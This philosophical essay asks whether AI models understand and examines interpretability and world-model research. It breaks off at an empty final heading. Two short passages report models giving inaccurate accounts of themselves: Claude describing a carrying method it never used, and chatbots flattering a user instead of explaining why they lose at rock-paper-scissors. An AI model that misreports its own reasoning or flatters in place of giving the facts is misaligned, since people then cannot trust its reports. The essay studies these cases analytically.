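Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside send in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone. Then they send a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. They call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions and his replies answers, but he doesn't know this. In time the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of a native speaker. He also answers questions about English stories, and to the people outside these answers look as good as his Chinese ones, but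 he understands only the English.

Searle reasoned that when he follows the rules, he is running the program as fully as any computer could, yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that running any program can't be enough for understanding, so a computer that has only the program doesn't understand either. In his view, it has rules for handling symbols but nothing that connects "hamburger" with hamburgers. Philosophers call the missing property intentionality, which means being about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather.

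### Three replies and Searle's answers

Defenders of strong AI often say that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stacks of symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle called this the systems reply. He answered that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle added that if sensible input and output with a program in between were enough for understanding, we might have to say that the stomach understands things too.

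Searle's answer relies on his assumption that if something inside a man understands Chinese, the man must understand it too, which is doubtful. Suppose the rules are really a chess engine, with the positions and moves written as squiggles. A man who memorized them could beat the world champion without knowing that he was playing a game. If someone asked him in English how a knight moves, he would have no idea, yet he would produce squiggles that were excellent knight moves, partly because of where the knights were. So the man's ignorance is poor evidence about what the memorized rules can do. The example removes Searle's reason for being sure that the system in his story doesn't understand Chinese, though it doesn't prove that the system does.

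Searle's picture also makes the program seem small. A language model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers typically does about two hundred billion multiplications and additions for each word fragment it produces. At one operation per second, the man would need more than six thousand years to write the first fragment. Slowness doesn't refute Searle. But people who find it obvious that nothing in the room understands are probably picturing a man with a thick manual, and intuitions based on that picture are unreliable for a process this large.

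The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with things in the world. Searle pointed out that this already concedes that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. That seems true of him, but the reply was about whether the robot understands. A person can understand what a hamburger is even though their brain receives only nerve impulses and no single neuron in it understands this.

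In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, a simulated brain copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

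Searle thought that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would also understand, and that it was an empirical question which materials could have those powers. But he never said what the powers are, so nobody can examine a machine to see whether it has them.

The disagreement is largely about whether a simulation of understanding would be real understanding. Simulating a cow produces no real milk, but simulating a pocket calculator produces real sums. Searle would say that the calculator doesn't know that "4" means four, which is presumably true, but it still gets the sums right.

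### What Searle grants

Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. In a footnote he says that understanding normally involves both having certain mental states and being right, and that he is concerned only with having the states. His argument therefore sets no limit on what a machine can do. If the rules were good enough to design a bridge or plan a military campaign, the bridge would stand and the campaign might succeed, even though the man following the rules would not know about either.

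Better machines can't refute Searle just by giving good answers, because he granted in 1980 that a machine could do that. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* says that ChatGPT and other large language models have finally refuted him. But a refutation would have to draw on what happens inside the models, or show that his argument was faulty all along.

Searle's example also makes it easy to confuse understanding with conscious experience, because the man's evidence that he doesn't understand Chinese is that it looks like squiggles to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject Searle's link between the two can hold that running a program creates understanding but not consciousness. On that view, how Chinese looks to the man doesn't settle whether the program understands it.

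### Block's machine

Searle said little about the rules in his room. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine whose workings are completely clear. Its programmers consider every conversation two people could type in an hour and record all those in which one party always responds sensibly. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. When the interrogator replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for the rest of the hour.

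This machine would pass a one-hour Turing test, but Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. Block concluded that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behavior as well as on the behavior itself. He compared the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius until you learn that the grandmasters are in effect playing each other, which also means he can never beat both of them.

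Block wrote that if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own and not its makers', just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. By the same reasoning, a program that has learned from translators how to translate differs from one that only repeats their sentences.

The performance definition ignores whatever happens inside the system, so Block's machine would awkwardly count as intelligent under it, at least for conversation. But Block specified that by "intelligence" he meant the possession of thought or reason, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Someone who claims that a machine is superhuman at chess or mathematics is comparing abilities. So one can agree with Block that his machine has the intelligence of a toaster and still use the performance definition to measure what machines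 can do.

### Why nobody could build it

The machine would need an impossible amount of tape. With a keyboard of 50 symbols, a conversation of 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, could be any of 50⁵⁰⁰⁰ strings, which is about 10⁸⁴⁹⁵. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but Block's rough figure for an hour of 100 meaningful sentences, each twenty words long, is still 10¹⁵⁰⁰, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

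Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough for that. But the numbers matter for machines that people can build. Turing expected a memory of about 10⁹ binary digits to be enough for his game, half of what he took to be the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A machine of that size can't store a separate reply for every conversation, and neither can one a trillion times larger. To respond sensibly to most of what people might type, it has to compress, which means working out an enormous number of different replies from a small stock of material.

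A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have nearly 10²⁰ entries. The multiplication method taught in school needs only a small times table and a rule for carrying, and it gives the right answer even for pairs that nobody has multiplied before. A short method that covers many cases often works because it follows some regularity in those cases.

So good performance in open-ended conversation is strong evidence of compression but much weaker evidence of understanding. A child can multiply 37 by 12 correctly without realizing that the answer is the number of eggs in 37 cartons of a dozen. A file-compression program can compress a novel but can't answer questions about its plot. ELIZA used a few tricks to reply to anything a user typed. Block suggested that a relatively small number of stored conversations, combined with tricks like these, might do as well as most people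 in a long test, because people get bored and start to ramble.

It matters which regularities the compressed method picks up. To answer any reasonable question about the man and his hamburger, a short program would probably have to keep track of who ordered what and whether anyone ate it. A state inside the system that tracks this and helps produce the answers is an internal representation. If a program has many of these, connected so that it can work out new cases, it is hard to say what its ability to use words still lacks. We need experiments to find out whether trained models have such representations, because good conversation alone isn't enough to tell.

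The strength of the evidence also depends on how many questions someone could have asked. The answers to a published exam with a hundred questions fit on a sheet of paper, so a perfect score may show only memorization. Lanier worries about lenient judges, who have a similar effect because they can accept the same vague reply as an answer to many different questions.

### Competence without comprehension

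The philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to Block's machine at a conference in 1978, three years before the paper came out. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without letting the search for a response grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block answered that this definition no longer judges intelligence by behavior alone, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine or person. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If it means avoiding exponential growth altogether, people may fail it, because our brains may only delay that growth. If delaying it for long enough is sufficient, some version of his machine may qualify.

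Dennett's best-known contribution here is the phrase "competence without comprehension", which he developed at length in his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). He credited the idea to both Darwin and Turing. Natural selection designs wings and eyes without understanding anything, and a computer does perfect arithmetic without needing to know what arithmetic is. Termites build tall, well-ventilated mounds, although no termite has a plan. Dennett compared such a mound with the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church it resembles, whose architect, Antoni Gaudí, had drawings and reasons for his design. Dennett held that comprehension comes late and is built up from many simpler competences, though he thought people tend to assume the reverse, that competence comes from comprehension.

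The best reply is that such competence is narrow and fails when circumstances change. Reed warblers are good parents, but a warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has grown much bigger than itself. Termites can't switch from their usual design to a bridge. Gaudí could have sketched a bridge in an afternoon, while natural selection would have needed an enormous number of generations to produce one. The chess engine that can't adjust to a new rule about knights has the same weakness. Understanding lets a person handle unfamiliar cases quickly, and people trying to run a company or win a war meet them all the time.

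This reply is strong, though slow adaptation matters less for a machine that can practice a new task millions of times overnight. Dennett could accept most of it, because he thought comprehension comes in degrees. But that weakens the support his phrase seems to give to the prediction that machines will outperform people at nearly everything while understanding nothing. If comprehension is made of competences, a machine that coped with unfamiliar cases as well as people do would presumably comprehend quite a lot.

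### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) brought the dispute closer to language models by arguing that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define form as the marks on the page, and meaning as the relation between those marks and what a speaker intends to communicate. They concluded that a system with only the marks can't learn this relation, because it has only one side of it.

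Their story has two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can reply with the sort of praise B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks for help. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it has nothing useful to say.

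The best reply is that one side of a relation can reveal a lot about the other side. Suppose someone who has never seen a map of France gets a table of the straight-line distances between its forty largest cities. She can draw the cities to scale from the numbers alone, but she can't tell which way is north or whether her drawing is a mirror image. Once she learns the true positions of any three cities that aren't in a line, she can work out the positions of all the others. Text may work similarly. People write what they do about bears and sticks partly because of what bears and sticks are like, so an octopus with enough text could learn how these things relate to each other. It would still lack the connection to actual bears. This may hardly matter for giving advice, because A can see the bear and knows which objects are sticks.

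Bender and Koller can answer that the three known cities are exactly what they meant, since these come from outside the table. That is a fair point about meaning as they define it, but their argument applies only to some systems. *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, which excludes models that go through the second stage of training. When a program checks a model's code in that stage, for instance, the score depends on what the code does as well as on how it looks. Many models also learn from images. The argument leaves open whether such systems have meaning.

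The bear example differs because it involves a prediction about performance. Current chatbots give usable advice about bears, but people have written a great deal on the subject, so a skeptic can say that the chatbots are only recombining that writing. A harder test would use a danger that nobody has described.

### A claim about a word and a claim about machines

People who say that there is no intelligence without understanding may mean that intelligence includes understanding by definition. Or they may mean that, in practice, a machine without understanding will perform badly at hard and varied tasks.

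Most of the philosophical arguments concern the word "intelligent", which Turing proposed to do without. Block's machine shows that our ordinary idea of intelligence depends partly on how behavior is produced. Searle's argument is about understanding, so it needs the added premise that intelligence requires understanding to show that a program isn't intelligent. If Searle is right and we accept that premise, a program that designs better drugs than any chemist would not be intelligent, but this would not change what it can do.

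The practical claim needs evidence about what systems can do. Chess engines and termites show that the claim is false for some difficult tasks. The size of Block's tape gives the claim some support, since it shows that a system needs more than stored answers to handle open-ended conversation. The cuckoo and the bear also support it, as examples of how competence might fail in unfamiliar cases. Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell, two computer scientists who have debated the dangers of AI, disagree partly about this claim.

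A skeptic can't easily use Searle's argument to show that machines will fail because they don't understand. The man in the room answers perfectly and understands nothing, so if such a room is possible, excellent performance doesn't require understanding in Searle's sense. The skeptic has to say that no such room could work in practice. That is a reasonable position, but it is a prediction, and a machine that succeeds at the task in question would count against it.

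## Do current AI systems represent what they talk about?

Knowing what goes on inside machines would make it easier to predict where they will fail. Lanier told UnHerd in 2023, "There's no fundamental representation inside these things." He said a model could write an essay as if Descartes and Derrida had collaborated, and that it might be interesting but wouldn't have any meaning in it. His reason was that nobody knows what an idea is, so nobody can represent one.

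That would be a good reason if engineers had to put the representations in by hand. But training adjusts a network's numbers until its predictions improve, and this might produce a state that tracks spiders or Texas without anyone having defined either. Similarly, breeders produced faster horses long before anyone could explain how muscles work. So we have to look inside the networks to find out whether Lanier is right.

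### Reading a network and changing it

A language model processes text in layers, often dozens of them. For every word or word fragment, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. Activations exist only while the model is processing a particular text, whereas the adjustable numbers stay fixed after training. The methods in this section examine activations rather than connecting an answer to training documents, as influence functions do.

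A probe is a small program that reads a feature from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose researchers want to know if a model tracks whether the hero of a story is indoors. They run the model on thousands of stories, save the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict "indoors" or "outdoors" from them. If the probe does much better than chance on new stories, the activations contain information about where the hero is.

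The model may not use this information, though. Someone who studied only correlations could easily conclude that brake lights slow a car, because they come on almost every time the driver presses the brake pedal.

To rule this out, researchers change the activations so that the hero counts as outdoors, let the model finish its computation, and check whether he now needs an umbrella in the output. Probing can show that a state tracks a feature, but only an intervention like this can show that the state also helps produce the output, as an internal representation must. The intervention has to be precise, because scrambling any layer badly enough will ruin the answer. In the best experiments, researchers predict which new answer a change should produce.

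### A network that learned a board game

The classic experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board, and a disc can change color many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, such as C5 or E3. The model never received the rules, a picture of the board, or information about which squares were neighbors.

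After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. The researchers trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time on games it had never seen, so the model hadn't simply memorized games.

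They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained network. But a slightly more complicated probe, a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer. The same kind was wrong about 26 percent of the time on the untrained network, so the probe can't have been computing the board by itself.

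For the intervention, the researchers chose a position, changed one disc on paper, and adjusted the activations until the probe read the new board. Each adjustment followed the rule

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, p(x) is the probe's reading of them, and B′ is the board with one disc changed. L is a penalty for any mismatch between p(x) and B′, and the term after α is its gradient. The rule moves the activations a small step, of size α, in the direction that lowers the penalty. Training works the same way, except that it changes the network's adjustable numbers instead of the activations. The researchers had to repeat the edit at several layers because later layers partly restored the original board.

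If the network used its board, it should now predict moves that were legal on the edited board, and it did. Judged against the edited board, its predictions averaged about 2.7 errors per position before the intervention and about 0.1 after. The intervention worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have appeared in its training data.

The linear probes did poorly partly because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels for the discs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and two colleagues found that the network sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or the opponent, not by whether they are black or white. With labels that matched this, linear probes read the board almost perfectly. When a probe fails, the researchers may have been looking for the wrong feature.

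Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and that, even without labeled examples, activations could be matched to squares with up to 99 percent accuracy.

These experiments show that learning to predict a sequence can produce an internal representation of whatever generates the sequence. But Othello has a 64-square board and fixed rules, while a chatbot learns from text on nearly every subject, and much of that text is wrong.

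### Texas, rabbits and sums

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Single units in such a network are hard to interpret because they usually respond to many unrelated things. So the team trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas. They traced which features strengthened which others on a given prompt. Because the substitute only approximates Claude, they then checked the result by intervening on Claude itself.

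In one test, researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could answer "Austin" because the two cities often appear together, or it could first work out that the state is Texas. The researchers found that it did both at once. When they suppressed the model's internal features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento", which an association between Dallas and Austin alone couldn't explain.

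They also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Claude's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they inserted a planned word in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. So at least some of the model's computation concerns words beyond the next one.

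To add 36 and 59, the model estimates that the sum is around 92 and separately works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. The feature for this last-digit step also becomes active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, when the model predicts the year of volume 36. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998. The citations contain no written sum, so the feature seems to represent addition rather than the plus sign.

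When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude said it had carried the 1, as taught in school. Researchers who examined its computation found no sign of carrying. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they wrote up the successes. They found planned words in only about half of the poems. Their results show that such mechanisms exist in a commercial chatbot, but not how common they are.

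### Words the model doesn't say

In July 2026 a team at Anthropic published a method that works on many prompts at once. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts that a model is disposed to put into words, whether or not it does so. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, from which the model reads off its next word, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

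J = E[∂h′/∂h]

In this formula, E is the average, h is the list of activations at the layer under study, and h′ is the list at the final layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. Multiplying a layer's current activations by J and converting the result into words as the final layer does gives a ranking of words that those activations generally make the model more likely to say. The averaging matters because a change in the activations might promote a word in one context by accident.

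The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, swaps produced the predicted answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

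Exchanging the animals took effect at earlier layers of the network than exchanging the answers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the pattern for "ant" simply contained a bit of "6", so that inserting it supplied the answer directly, both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

A second test was less successful. A person who believes that the country in question is China can use that one belief to name its capital, language and continent. The researchers swapped one concept for another in the model across sixteen kinds of questions, about countries, months, animals and numbers. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swapping worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers elsewhere,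 or that their method can't find them because it only looks for concepts with a single-word name in the model's vocabulary.

Anthropic invited outside researchers, including Dehaene, Naccache and Nanda, to assess this work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda, who now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated several of the experiments with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The tests across languages worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic didn't, possibly because the model is weaker or because of mistakes in the setup. The two-step questions seemed to work until he noticed that inserting the final answer was always more effective than inserting the intermediate step, as a skeptic would predict, though he thinks his questions may have been too easy. He is still convinced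 that models have a kind of working memory in which they keep intermediate results.

So Lanier's statement, taken literally, is false. These models have internal states that track Texas or spiders, and changing those states changes the answers in ways that make sense only if the model was using them. The evidence now extends beyond a single toy network, although most of what we know about commercial models comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models.

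Lanier could point to the word "fundamental", accepting that models have states that track spiders but denying that those states mean anything. Searle would similarly say that the man in the Chinese Room has only found more squiggles. No intervention can refute this version of Lanier's claim. But like Searle's argument, it sets no limit on what the models can do, so it doesn't help Lanier explain why their output is a mash-up, as he was using the claim to do.

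These results also don't settle whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces them by comparison with the thoughts that people are aware of. In a commentary, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind this comparison, hold that being conscious of something just means having it available throughout the mind for reasoning and report. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers, in the same commentary, distinguish this availability from conscious experience. They think the findings modestly raise the probability that Claude has such experience, but they remain very unsure. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face that repeats a small part of the work, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

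### Orbits without gravity

A system can represent many things and still lack a world model, which would connect them well enough for the system to work out what would happen in new cases. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but he didn't have a correct account of the force that moved them. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation supplied one later that century, and it also applied to tides, comets and falling apples.

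Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan used this history as a test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it a little further, on a small number of examples, to state the force acting on a planet. According to Newton, this force is

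F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the network had been using something like this law all along, a few examples should have been enough for it to get the forces right.

The network predicted forces poorly. The researchers had a program search for the simplest formula that fitted its predictions, and it found a different wrong formula for each sample of solar systems. One contained the sine of a distance, which does not appear in Newton's law of gravity. The same search recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a method that had access to the true masses and positions, so the search had not caused the errors. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits and for little else.

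The system that Vafa and his colleagues tested made excellent predictions of orbits without learning the forces that explain them. One can object that the test was unfair, since Kepler showed that orbits can be predicted without forces, so training didn't require the system to learn them. Even so, the result counts against the common hope that a system trained on enough predictions will discover the principles behind them.

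The network was small and trained only on orbits, unlike language models, whose training data includes thousands of physics textbooks. The team also gave several commercial language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, some examples of forces and asked them to supply the rest. The formulas that fitted their answers weren't Newton's either, although all of the models could presumably have recited his law.

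In the same paper, researchers took a network trained on Othello moves and trained it further to write out the board. It often got the color of some discs wrong, yet the faulty board allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network seems to have treated boards that allowed the same moves as much the same, because it was originally trained only to predict moves. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that a probe can read nearly every square from a network's activations, since a network can contain information, and even use it, without relying on it to learn something new.

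In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan, Mullainathan and two colleagues trained networks on taxi routes in Manhattan. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from those directions included streets that don't exist, some of them running over other streets. Forcing a detour at just 1 percent of turns cut one network's success rate to about two thirds, whereas a driver with a rough but connected mental map would have gone around the block.

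### Definitions without use

Language models may pass tests of a concept without understanding it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks, Vafa and Mullainathan, 2025) begins with why exams work. A teacher can't check every use of a concept, so she asks a few questions and assumes that a student who answers them correctly has understood it. This works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and good questions catch those. If a machine misunderstands in ways that no person would, it can pass the exam without having the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

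Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognize examples, produce its own, and edit a text so that the text became an example or stopped being one. They scored failures on a scale from 0, for perfect answers, to 1, for answers no better than chance. The average was 0.55 for recognizing examples and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. On a yes-or-no question, 0.55 means that slightly more than a quarter of the answers were wrong.

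In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no. Every model tested also contradicted itself at least occasionally when judging examples it had produced.

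People do this too. Many students can define a Nash equilibrium but can't find one, and the study would be stronger if it had also given the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. The models it tested are from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones surely make fewer of these mistakes, and they can usually work through a problem in writing before they answer. But the argument about exams applies to any system whose mistakes differ from ours, even one that makes few of them.

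Narayanan and Mitchell take a similar view of exams in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, based on how chatbots perform in practice. They point out that chatbots have passed the bar exam, but courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs with citations that chatbots had made up. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, also plays rock-paper-scissors with each new chatbot. He lets it go first, then picks whatever beats its choice. When he asks how he keeps winning, it typically compliments him on reading robot minds. Almost none gave the actual reason, which is that he could see the chatbot's move before making his own.

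An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests one way a model could have a usable representation of a concept and still apply it so badly. They gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude evidently had information about the language in at least two forms, one for answering questions and another for writing, and the swap changed only the first.

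If the same is true of rhyme schemes, a model could define ABAB from one set of representations and write verse from another. Nobody has shown that this happens in potemkin cases, but it would explain them. It would also fit the arithmetic example, in which Claude got the sum right and described a method it hadn't used.

The same team suppressed the ten most active of these word-like patterns at each point in the text, across many layers. In the strongest version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on questions that need two steps, like the one about the spider. Its score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, hardly changed. So a model can lose much of its ability to combine facts and still score high on such an exam, which is a different kind of evidence for the suspicion about exams.

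### Understanding in degrees

Some philosophers think that with evidence this mixed, we should stop asking for a yes-or-no answer. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz treat understanding as seeing connections and distinguish three levels of it.

A model has what they call conceptual understanding when it connects the different appearances of one thing. The addition feature that responds to sums and to journal volumes is a plausible case. So are the features Lindsey and colleagues found for the idea of an opposite, which were active for prompts in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from the English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages.

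State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and tracking those facts as they change. A model that links Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin has some of this understanding, and so does a network that updates its representation of an Othello board after every move.

Principled understanding requires a single method that accounts for many facts, in place of a list of them. The clearest known case is tiny. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and four colleagues trained a network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 112 plus 3 makes 2. They showed it about a third of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorized these and failed on the rest. Much later in training it began to get nearly all of them right. The researchers found that it had come to represent each number as an angle, and was combining the angles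 with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The two numbers are a and b, and w is chosen so that 113 steps make a whole number of full turns. The network in effect adds the numbers by turning a pointer twice, once for each number, and this gives the right answer for sums that were not in its training data. The orbit network did not learn a similarly general method for gravity.

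Beckmann and Queloz don't think this makes models much like us. They point out that a model often runs several mechanisms at once, such as a remembered link from Dallas to Austin alongside a two-step inference. People value understanding partly because it replaces many separate facts with something short enough to keep in mind. A model with billions of adjustable numbers has less need for this compression, and may keep its rules of thumb after learning the principle. This makes its mistakes harder to predict, because we can't tell from a correct answer which mechanism produced it.

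Beckmann and Queloz's scheme is more useful than a single verdict because each level suggests its own experiment. Its weakness is that the lowest level applies the word "understanding" too loosely. A thermostat connects many different cold days by responding to them all in the same way, but few people would say it understands cold. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that a thermostat has one connection and a language model has millions, but then the number and organization of the connections would matter more than having a concept at all.

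In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and the complexity scientist David Krakauer cited a 2022 survey that asked 480 researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense; 51 percent said yes and 49 percent said no. They described human understanding as resting on concepts and compact models of cause and effect, which let people generalize from little experience. Language models rely on statistical patterns at a scale no person could handle. Mitchell and Krakauer asked whether this should count as a different kind of understanding or as very good prediction without understanding.

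They also warned that high test scores can be misleading. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, scored almost as well as people at picking the assumption that makes an argument work. Other researchers then found that it was relying on words like "not", which were more common in the right answers. When they balanced the test to remove this clue, BERT did no better than chance. Mitchell later told Narayanan that she wasn't sure it was even meaningful to ask whether machines really think, because "thinking" isn't a scientific term.

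If understanding means using words correctly in new cases, the question is easier to answer, and current models understand some things. Otherwise it is hard to explain why an intervention that turns a spider into an ant also turns eight legs into six. But the models' understanding can be patchy even within a single concept, as the rhyme schemes show, and we can't tell where the gaps are from fluent answers or exam results.

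Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence by taking concepts that a current model defines correctly but misapplies, finding the representation behind each definition, and changing it to see whether the model's applications change too. If the applications stay the same, the model has learned the definition separately from the skill of applying it. Otherwise, its mistakes have some other cause, and more practice might remove them.

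## What does "superhuman intelligence" measure?

If more practice stopped a model from making mistakes with rhyme schemes, it would be better at verse, but would it be more intelligent, and by how much? Calling a machine "1000x smarter" than humans, as Wang did, seems to assume that intelligence is a quantity, like weight. If it isn't, a skeptic may suspect that "superhuman intelligence" doesn't mean anything.

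### A formula for intelligence

The most ambitious attempt to define such a quantity is mathematical. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through many psychologists' definitions and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is a performance definition. They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π, which can be anything that chooses actions, including a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. An environment, μ, is anything that takes those actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Σ means adding up these values over every environment that a computer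 could simulate and whose total reward stays within this scale.

K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A trillion coin flips would almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of results. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

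There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favored the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same rule. The expected answer to "What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

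Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher. The formula doesn't help Wang, because no agent can score as much as 1, so nothing could score a thousand times as much as an agent with more than 0.001.

The formula is also hard to apply because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and expected people to use approximations.

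### Two bits can reverse a ranking

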